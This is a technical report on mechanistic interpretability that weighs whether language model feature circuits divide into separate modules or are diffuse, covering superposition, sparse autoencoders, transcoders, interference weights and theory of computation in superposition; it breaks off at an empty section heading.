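# Whether language model circuits divide into separate modules of features

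## Features, circuits and the graphs they form

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Researchers break a language model's internal activity into features, which are directions in that activity. Each feature represents one property of the text, such as being in French. Researchers then trace circuits, the sets of features and connections that produce a given behaviour. They disagree about whether these circuits are separate parts of the model.

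In the modular view, a circuit is a module, meaning a group of units with many strong connections to each other and few or weak connections to units outside the group. In the opposing view, the causes of the computation are spread over so many units and weak connections that no small module accounts for it, and any boundary a researcher draws comes from the method. Both views are claims about a graph, so both depend on what counts as a unit and as a connection.

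### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. The MLP consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a nonlinear function to it (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero) and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, back to the vector. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then

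x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer.

Each layer only adds to the running vector, so the vector is always the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every head and MLP reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. A neuron in layer 3 can affect a neuron in layer 20 only through this stream. Many more neurons than dimensions share the stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one. Still, a single attention head often uses only 64 dimensions, and two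 heads can write to entirely separate dimensions and never interact.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a circuit diagram. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

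A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but many more that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly active too. If most features are absent from most texts, this interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can cut the small errors to zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. Neurons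 can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues work out a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, where the prediction loss is lower if the neuron fires on two of the features (about 0.7) than if it fires on only one (about 0.8).

### How researchers extract features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It works in two steps, an encoder that computes how active each feature is and a decoder that adds up the features' directions:

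f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ the attempt to rebuild it, fᵢ(x) the activation of feature i and dᵢ that feature's direction; W, b and c are weights and biases that the SAE learns. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M.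 The reconstruction error made up 1–15% of the variance, and they include it in their graphs as an extra kind of node.

An SAE describes a state of the model but not how the MLP turned one state into the next. Tracing a feature before the MLP to a feature after it means going through many neurons, and the strength of the link changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The training loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus the same kind of sparsity penalty, where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Each transcoder feature thus has a read direction, which determines when it activates, and a write direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features.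 When the researchers inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of each MLP is therefore a sum of contributions from features at its own layer and earlier ones. This shortens the graph. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that its causal structure can differ from that of the underlying model. The choice of dictionary therefore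 affects the graph in which researchers look for modules. The transcoder also only approximates the MLPs it replaces. When 10 million features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

### Measuring a connection

Ablation is the most direct way to find out what a unit does. A researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the model and compares the output with the original. The two versions can give different results because zeroing also removes whatever the unit contributes on every input, which averaging preserves.

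Ablation needs a separate run for each unit, which is slow with millions of features. Attribution estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each unit's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. If a feature has activation 2 and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is 1, meaning that removing the feature should lower the output by about 1. The estimate is exact when the output changes linearly with the activation and inaccurate when it doesn't. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimated the effects of units in the first MLP and the early residual stream, and they switched to a slower version that adds up gradients at ten points between the original and ablated activations.

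Both of these measures depend on the input. A virtual weight is a property of the wiring. It is the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction a later feature reads, and it gives the amount that one unit of activity in the earlier feature adds to the later feature's input. The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues' work on transformer circuits, where it joins whole layers: multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another, however far apart they are. For transcoder features, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct attribution from one feature to another splits neatly into

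(activation of the earlier feature) × (write direction · read direction)

The activation, unlike the dot product, varies from prompt to prompt. Effects that travel through attention heads add terms that depend on where the heads attend.

### Four graphs

This report examines the claim that a model's graph of features divides into groups with many more connections within them than between them, and that these groups are the circuits. Researchers draw at least four different graphs of features, and the claim could be true for one and false for another.

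An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. Each edge is an activation times a virtual weight, plus any contribution through attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so the contributions to each feature add up exactly, but the graph does not explain why the heads attended where they did. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Because pruning makes the graph small, its size is not evidence that the remaining features form a module.

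A circuit for one behaviour covers many prompts. To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, for example, Marks and colleagues collect examples, estimate how much each feature and edge affects the choice of verb form, and keep those whose average effect exceeds a threshold. Features are selected for their effect on one chosen output, so a feature can qualify even if it also contributes to many other behaviours. The procedure does not measure what else the feature connects to.

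A graph with virtual weights as edges covers the whole model and doesn't require a prompt. It is enormous, because nearly every feature overlaps somewhat with every later one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. Many of these may be interference weights, which are by-products of features sharing dimensions and either do nothing for the model's predictions or make them worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying single prompts instead.

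The co-activation graph joins features that are active together, without using the model's weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, link two SAE features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations across the tokens of a prompt have a correlation above 0.9. They drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treat each remaining connected cluster as a component. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, build a similar graph from joint importance instead of joint activity. They link two neurons when both rank among the top five in their layers, by attribution, on the same prompts more often than expected from how often each ranks there individually.

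The wiring between a model's components need not match how they are active together. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed wiring from products of the heads' weight matrices and joint activity from correlations in the size of the heads' outputs, and found only a weak relation between them.

### One model, modular and not modular

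A model with four features is enough to show how the graphs can differ. Two early features detect French text and Python code. Two later features promote a French article and a closing bracket, and each activates only when its input exceeds 1.5. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with the French features writing and reading along (1, 0) and the Python features along (0.6, 0.8). Each early feature has activation 2 when its kind of text is present, and no text contains both kinds.

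| Connection | Virtual weight | Input it supplies when the early feature is active | Does the later feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text → French article | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| French text → closing bracket | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Python code → closing bracket | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Python code → French article | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

In the co-activation graph the French pair and the Python pair are perfectly separate, and the attribution graph of any prompt contains one pair and nothing of the other. In the graph of virtual weights, both early features connect to both later ones. Only 63% of the total weight lies inside the pairs, where chance alone would put 50%. (The gap between those two shares is the modularity score Q.)

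If the model stays the same but every document is now Python code with French comments, both early features are active at once. All four features then fire together, the co-activation graph becomes a single group, and the attribution graph gains the two cross-connections. Whether this model is modular therefore depends on both the graph and the data used to build it.

Separate groups of weights do not guarantee a division of labour either. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested a network made of two densely wired halves of 100 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity, so the halves needed to exchange only one bit. With Q at 0.35, out of a possible 0.5, the halves could still show little or no specialisation in their own digits.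 On two of the three measures used, specialisation began to rise only once fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. A later, broader version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialisation appears only when features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and is more likely when the network's resources are tight. These are toy networks rather than language models, but they show that grouped wiring does not always produce grouped function.

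### Few active, few connected, grouped

The word "sparse" covers two properties of a model, and people easily mistake either of them for modularity.

Sparse activity means that few features are active at a time. Cross-layer transcoders are designed this way, with on the order of a hundred active features per token out of hundreds of thousands or millions. Sparse activity does not limit how many connections each feature has. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs placed before and after an MLP give sparse activations with dense dependencies between them. With 32 features active on each side, a token can involve up to 1,024 links. They therefore penalised the links themselves, measuring each by how much the output feature changes with the input feature. The links became much sparser, with only slightly worse reconstruction. The method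 achieved far less on a model with randomised weights, which suggests that some of this sparsity comes from training.

A network can be sparsely connected without dividing into groups. If each of 1,000 features is linked to ten others at random, every feature has few connections, yet about nine-tenths of the links from any hundred features chosen in advance will go to features outside the set. A network can also be modular without being sparsely connected, as when Béna and Goodman's two dense halves share only a handful of links. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that models trained to have few connections yield circuits roughly 16 times smaller, but this result concerns the number of connections, not how they are grouped. Such training can still produce groups. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026),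 functional modules emerged in networks trained on several tasks with a penalty on connections, even though the penalty doesn't specify any boundaries.

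## The case that circuits are modular underneath superposition

Defenders of the modular view expect a language model's weights to look dense even if its circuits are modular, and they attribute the density to compression. If a model with a few thousand dimensions represents millions of features, it has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of features, so the connections between features have to share parameters. On this view, undoing the compression would reveal a more clearly modular network.

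In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic hypothesised that trained networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have the same features, each with its own neuron and no interference. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* similarly describes superposition as the idea that a dense model approximates "a much larger untangled sparse network". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* turns this idea into a research programme of finding the interference weights, removing them, and identifying the circuits in the sparse model that remains.

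The argument for modules starts from the claim that most features are specialised. A feature that promotes a French article depends on the gender and number of the coming noun, but not on the depth of nested brackets in a Python file. In a larger network with one neuron per feature, it would need only a handful of inputs, mostly from other French features. The larger network would therefore have few connections, grouped by behaviour. The extra connections in the trained network would all be interference weights.

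A weight matrix between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions contains about 16.8 million parameters. If each space represents a million features, there are a trillion pairs of features, so the matrix can't set every pair's connection independently. It has enough parameters for an average of about 17 independent connections per feature. If every useful connection needs its own setting, nearly all of the trillion connections must be unintended.

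### How overlap fills in the missing connections

Rotating the axes doesn't change the dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions, so we can assume that one of them lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the dot product is 1/√d. With d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

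Suppose that 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1. Each adds an error of about 0.016, positive or negative, to the reading of any other feature. Independent errors grow with the square root of their number, so the total is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale, √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions, to work out how wide a layer must be to compute many logical functions at once.

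An error of 0.16 is small next to a signal of 1, and a ReLU with a slightly negative bias removes most of it. But the largest of a million normally distributed errors is nearly five times the typical size, so with a million features, some inactive feature will read about 0.75, while the weakest of the 100 active features may read only about 0.6. No single threshold would then classify every feature correctly. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that a width proportional to k log m is enough to read m features accurately on a typical input. Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible combination of k active features requires a width that grows roughly with k². A model can therefore store a great many features in a small width if few are active at a time and occasional mistakes are acceptable.

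The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose that a matrix M stores N intended connections of strength 1. The simplest way to build it is to add up one term per connection:

M = r₁w₁ᵀ + r₂w₂ᵀ + … + r_N w_Nᵀ

where wᵢ is the direction that the earlier feature writes and rᵢ the direction that the later feature reads. The virtual weight between two features with no intended connection is then a sum of N accidental terms. Each is the product of two overlaps of about 1/√d, so its size is about 1/d, and the sum is about √N/d. With a million intended connections and d = 4,096, that comes to 1,000/4,096, or 0.24. Nearly every one of the trillion pairs has a virtual weight of roughly this size, although only one pair in a million is meant to have any. The noise grows as large as the signal when N reaches d², which is the number of parameters in the matrix.

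So under superposition, the observed graph should be dense even if the intended graph is extremely sparse. Discarding the small weights does not recover the intended graph. An accidental weight exceeds 1 only when it is about four times its typical size, which happens in roughly one in 50,000 pairs. A trillion pairs would therefore include about 20 million accidental weights above 1, compared with a million intended connections.

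Treating feature directions as random is a simplification, because training arranges features to suit the data. Olah and colleagues trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never appeared together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and included very large negative values, probably because overlap does no harm between features that never appear together. This makes modules harder to find in raw weights, since some of the strongest connections may run between groups that never operate together. Overlap can also be useful. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to detect.

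### A toy model with known connections

When the features on both sides of a weight matrix are in superposition, the connections between them are too. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. To study it, they built networks whose intended connections they knew in advance.

Their first network is the one from the earlier work on toy models, under a new interpretation. It compresses a list of features x into a smaller vector h and tries to recover the list:

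h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Elhage and colleagues treated this as a model of storage, but it can also be seen as a tiny circuit in which each feature should connect only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, there are 10,000 virtual weights, and only the 100 on the diagonal are intended. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the model from different random seeds. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared feature-to-output weights in two small language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

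In one respect the first network was too easy, because interference weights in a language model can be as large as real ones. The feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in Bricken and colleagues' model is an example. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second network to imitate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where v is a constant −0.1 and A is a matrix of connections that they chose. The network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only inside a block, with about a tenth of the possible connections present and each given a random strength between 0 and 1. The target therefore has about 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones.

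In this network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. Many of the real weights are small to begin with, and training shrinks them further. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically overlap by 0.25, so an interference weight can easily exceed a real one.

Olah and colleagues built the eight modules into the target, mainly because the block structure stopped the two trained copies from always settling into the same arrangement, which would have left nothing to compare. The experiment is good evidence that compression can hide modules, but it doesn't show whether training produces them. The researchers also couldn't find a version that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to convergence, and they present the study as preliminary.

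They offer two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares each observed weight with an ideal one, the weight that the connection would have without superposition:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

Under the second definition, a weight is real if removing it alone raises the model's loss by more than a small threshold (0.0001 in their tests), and interference otherwise. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.9 and the trained network has 0.7. Under the first definition, the connection contains −0.2 of interference, but under the second the whole connection is real because the network gets worse without it.

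Applying the first definition to a language model would mean expanding the model into its features and training the virtual weights directly. Olah and colleagues warn that this training could change the features or add useful connections that the original model never had, so the small network does not fully determine the "larger sparse network". The second definition avoids this problem but requires testing each weight separately, and ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues compared substitutes that need less computation in their toy network, including the size of a weight, its average effect on the later feature and how often it has any effect. Some were promising when judged by how much of the real weights' total benefit they kept, rather than by how many real weights they found.

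Even treating each weight as a real weight plus noise may be too simple. If two features both need to be doubled, and the model stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension, one weight with the value 2 doubles both. The two connections are completely separate in the graph of features, but they share a single parameter, which cannot be divided between them, and neither connection is noise. Olah and colleagues suspect that weights in superposition may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum, which would make it harder to recover the intended weights by compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing sparse signals from few linear measurements.

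Interference weights also affect what a model does, so a modular graph without them would describe an idealised version of the model. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that produce wrong outputs. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced.

### Many circuits in one network

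Copying features through a narrow space involves almost no computation. The modular view also requires that circuits with different jobs can run on shared neurons without ruining one another's results. Mathematical work shows that they can under certain assumptions.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that receives m on-off features and must compute the logical AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. For 100 features this takes 4,950 neurons. Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To find the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both features. If both are on, all these neurons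 fire. If only one is on, a neuron fires only when its subset contains another active feature, which is rare when few features are active.

The number of neurons this needs grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Over many layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, if extra layers clean up the noise between steps. These results hold in the limit of very large networks with sparse on-off features. They also assume that each gate in the target circuit takes at most two inputs, so the theory assumes sparse connections rather than deriving them.

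Computing with features in superposition takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that about √m′ log m′ neurons can compute m′ pairwise ANDs, whereas as few as log m′ can be enough to represent m′ features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a general gap between storing the outputs of a family of tasks and being able to compute any task in it. A model is likely to run out of room for connections long before it runs out of room for features, which again favours few connections per feature.

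*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from logic gates to whole networks. It shows how to compress T small networks, each with n parameters, into one large network when their tasks are unrelated. If at most k tasks are needed at a time, the large network requires about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of parameters limits how many small networks fit, so together they can have many more neurons than the large one.

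Some of the original error calculations were wrong for networks with several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) uses a different construction, which copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies to get its value. For any given circuit neuron, two circuits share at most one of these copies, and the assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep sharing neurons. The main source of error is that signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons, and in the next layer the inactive circuits' weights pass some of this back to the active circuits as noise.

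For circuits of width d in a network of width D, with z circuits active at once, the maximum number of circuits is roughly

T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. With D = 16,384, d = 16 and z = 10, this gives about 10,000 circuits, compared with 1,024 if each circuit had its own neurons. With z = 32 the advantage disappears. The saving depends heavily on how few circuits run at once. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory on a network with hand-written weights that performs many small rotations. The construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For the circuits' neurons to outnumber the network's at that level, the network has to be more than 250 times as wide as a single circuit, so an experiment on a laptop leaves little room for superposition.

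This theory removes one objection to modules by showing that a network can contain thousands of separate circuits even if its neurons respond to many unrelated things and its weights look hopelessly mixed. But the theorists assume from the start that the circuits are separate. Bushnaq and Mendel acknowledge that nobody knows whether real-world data is sparse in the way that would lead a network to learn such circuits.

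### What a trained network did instead

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the pairwise AND problem to see which solution it would learn. The network had 100 inputs, with three on at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. The theoretical solution leaves most weights at zero, but in the trained network every neuron had a substantial weight on every input and contributed to every output.

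The solution is simple all the same. Each neuron's weights take one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs and class C the negative weight on both. Class B₁ has the positive weight on the first input only, and B₂ on the second only. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, they produce these outputs:

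| Neurons | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons in each class reduces it. Combining the four classes differently gives any other logical function of the two inputs. Newgas found the dense solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair of inputs its own neuron.

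Defenders of the modular view can fairly reply that the hypothesis concerns the graph of features, where each output still depends on only two inputs. The circuit is dense at the level of neurons, as expected under superposition. Newgas's result is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that a network with enough neurons will keep its circuits separate.

The network also had only one layer of computation and received clean inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that this setup leaves out the main reason for circuits to connect sparsely to neurons, since the most damaging noise first appears in the second layer. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors trained single-layer toy models and also found that circuits did not connect sparsely. The circuits did connect sparsely when Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer.

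### From rare activity to few connections

The case for modules depends on two inferences that don't follow from superposition alone. The first is that rarely active features have few connections, and the second is that features with few connections form groups.

A feature can fire rarely and still depend on hundreds of others. One that fires only on sarcastic product reviews, for instance, might add up weak evidence from many words, the punctuation and the star rating. The argument for superposition is consistent with this, because interference depends on how many features are active together, not on how many could contribute to each one.

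The parameter count closes part of this gap, but only for connections that must be set individually. A matrix can also produce dense patterns with few parameters. If a feature for French text writes along a direction that 50,000 French-word features read, a single term in the matrix creates 50,000 connections that are useful rather than interference. Language has many such regularities, where one fact about the text is relevant to a large class of words. The intended graph could therefore combine sparse, specific connections with very dense, general ones.

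The pairwise AND problem shows why the second step can fail. Each output depends on only two of the 100 inputs, so the intended graph is very sparse. But any split of the inputs into two halves of 50 leaves 2,500 of the 4,950 outputs needing one input from each half. The task therefore has no modules to find, even if a researcher removes all the interference.

A defender must therefore also argue that the work the model learns divides into parts that share little information, and that something in training favours a solution that keeps those parts separate. Unless the second claim is true, a network can solve a divisible problem in a way that mixes the parts.

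### Would ordinary training favour modules?

Biologists have faced a similar question, because networks in living things are often modular but computer simulations of evolution tend to produce tangled ones. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simulated circuits of logic gates. With a fixed goal, such as checking whether one pair of inputs differed AND another pair differed, the circuits were usually not modular. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every few generations between this version and one with OR in place of AND. Both versions need the same two comparisons, and the circuits evolved a module for each comparison. Such a circuit can adapt to the switch with a few changes. Modules generally did not appear when successive goals shared no subproblems.

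Language contains many subproblems that recur in different combinations, because every topic uses the same grammar. But ordinary pretraining looks more like the fixed goal. The objective is always to predict the next token, and each update averages over a varied batch of text, so the model rarely has to abandon one task and adapt quickly to another. Training in stages, for example on general text and then on conversations, is closer to a changing goal, but the goal shifts only a few times and doesn't alternate regularly. The comparison is also loose because evolution in these simulations makes a few random mutations at a time, which makes small, self-contained changes valuable, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once.

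Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve even when the goal never changes, if selection penalises connections. Their simulated networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. Selection for performance alone mostly produced networks that weren't modular. Adding a penalty on connections produced much more modular ones, which also adapted faster to new tasks. Brains have a physical reason for such a penalty, since nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

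Standard language model training has no such penalty for each nonzero weight. The nearest equivalent is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and can favour many small connections over a few large ones. Suppose that 100 earlier features carry the same information and a later feature needs a total input of 1. A single connection of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while a hundred connections of strength 0.01 supply the same input with a total penalty of 0.01. If the penalty were on the number of connections, it would be 1 for the first solution and 100 for the second. Newgas trained with weight decay, partly because real training runs use it, and got the dense solution. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have few connections because their training procedure, unlike ordinary training, sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step.

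Superposition itself is the best candidate for something that penalises connections in ordinary models. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. An extra connection that carries little signal therefore makes the output worse, and training would tend to remove it. This would fix the weakest part of the modular argument, because the same compression that hides the sparse graph would also push the model to learn one. They make the prediction tentatively, and allow that other parts of a transformer, such as normalisation or attention, might suppress the noise instead. Linsefors's supporting experiments also used a squared-error loss, which is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition because it lets a network place two circuits on top of each other in the same neurons.

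Even a strong penalty on connections produces modules only where the task can be divided, as it could between the two sides of the retina in Clune, Mouret and Lipson's experiment. French grammar and Python syntax can probably be separated in this way, but a feature for plural nouns is useful for verb agreement, pronoun choice and arithmetic word problems. Noise might trim its connections to the few dozen that matter most, but these would still contribute to several different behaviours.

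## The case that the computation is diffuse

A feature that serves several behaviours, such as the one for plural nouns, fits poorly with the modular view but is typical on the diffuse view. Defenders of the diffuse view can accept that a model has features, many of them easy to interpret, but they deny that the features divide into groups. Text prediction rewards the use of any evidence, however slight, so almost any feature could improve almost any prediction a little. With no penalty on extra connections, a model should accumulate a huge number of small, useful ones, and any boundary a researcher draws around a circuit will cut thousands of them.

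### Four claims under one name

People who call a model's computation diffuse may mean any of four things, and only one of them flatly contradicts modularity.

| Claim | Can the model still have modules? |
|---|---|
| Many units share the work | Yes, if most of their connections stay inside the group |
| Several units can do the same job | Yes, if the duplicates belong to the same group |
| The route changes with context | Yes, if each route stays inside a stable group |
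| No group has a sparse boundary | No |

Suppose that 500 features each connect to 50 others in the same set and to two outside it. The computation is spread over all 500, but about 96% of each feature's connections are within the set, so the set is a large module. A researcher who expects a circuit of ten features would probably call the computation diffuse.

Duplication mainly makes the tests misleading. If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant under ablation. Duplication counts against modularity only when the copies sit in different groups, because the job then belongs to no single group. Computation that takes different routes on different prompts is harder to classify. A model might use one set of features for short prompts and another for long ones, and each set could be a module. But if the same features combine with different ones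 on every prompt, adding up the connections over many prompts will link all the features together.

### Many weak connections

If a feature has five inputs of weight 1 inside its circuit and 10,000 inputs of weight 0.001 outside it, and every input has activation 1, the circuit contributes 5. If the outside weights all have the same sign, they contribute 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 in that direction. When that sign is positive, a diagram of the five strong inputs leaves out two thirds of the total input. If the signs are random, the outside inputs largely cancel, and their total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 in size, which a researcher can ignore. The outside weights are the same size in both cases, so a researcher can't tell the cases apart by weight size alone.

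The agreement doesn't have to be complete. If 55% of the outside inputs are positive and 45% negative, they add 1. For inputs that vary from prompt to prompt, the correlation between them determines the result. If n inputs each vary by about w, and each pair has correlation ρ, their total varies by about

w √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the weak inputs are uncorrelated, their combined effect is 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 1, and a correlation of 0.25 raises it to 5, as much as the whole circuit supplies. The dispute therefore depends on whether weak inputs are correlated. Interference from random overlaps should mostly cancel, but useful weak connections should not, because training would push them in the same direction and many of the features behind them are active in the same texts.

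The argument applies only to the part of the inputs' total that varies between prompts, because a constant part carries no information and works like a change to the feature's bias. The example also needs 10,000 inputs to be active at once. With a hundred active features, as in a typical cross-layer transcoder, weights of 0.001 can add at most 0.1. The small number of active features supports the modular view less than it seems to, because a sparse dictionary is trained to suppress faint activity. If thousands of faint signals do matter, much of their effect will end up in the reconstruction error, which the graph does not break down into features.

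Some evidence from the output layer favours cancellation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines the thousands of components that push down the score of any given token. A rejected candidate token received much the same downward push as an arbitrary one. Randomly shuffling the signs changed the share of the model needed to reach 90% of that push by no more than a percentage point. About three quarters of the push was constant across positions in the study's baseline model, compared with half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen. These measurements concern direct effects on output tokens, and the inputs to features in the middle of a model could behave differently.

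Organised groups can also cancel out and leave a small total. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studies attention heads that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Some of these heads support the correct answer and others oppose it. In one model, removing the supporters lowered the readout for the correct answer by 0.25 nats (a unit of log-probability) and removing the opponents raised it by 0.29, but removing both changed almost nothing. Similarly, the 10,000 outside inputs might consist of 5,000 that add 5 and 5,000 that subtract 5, which would look like noise until something disturbed one group.

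### The argument from complex systems

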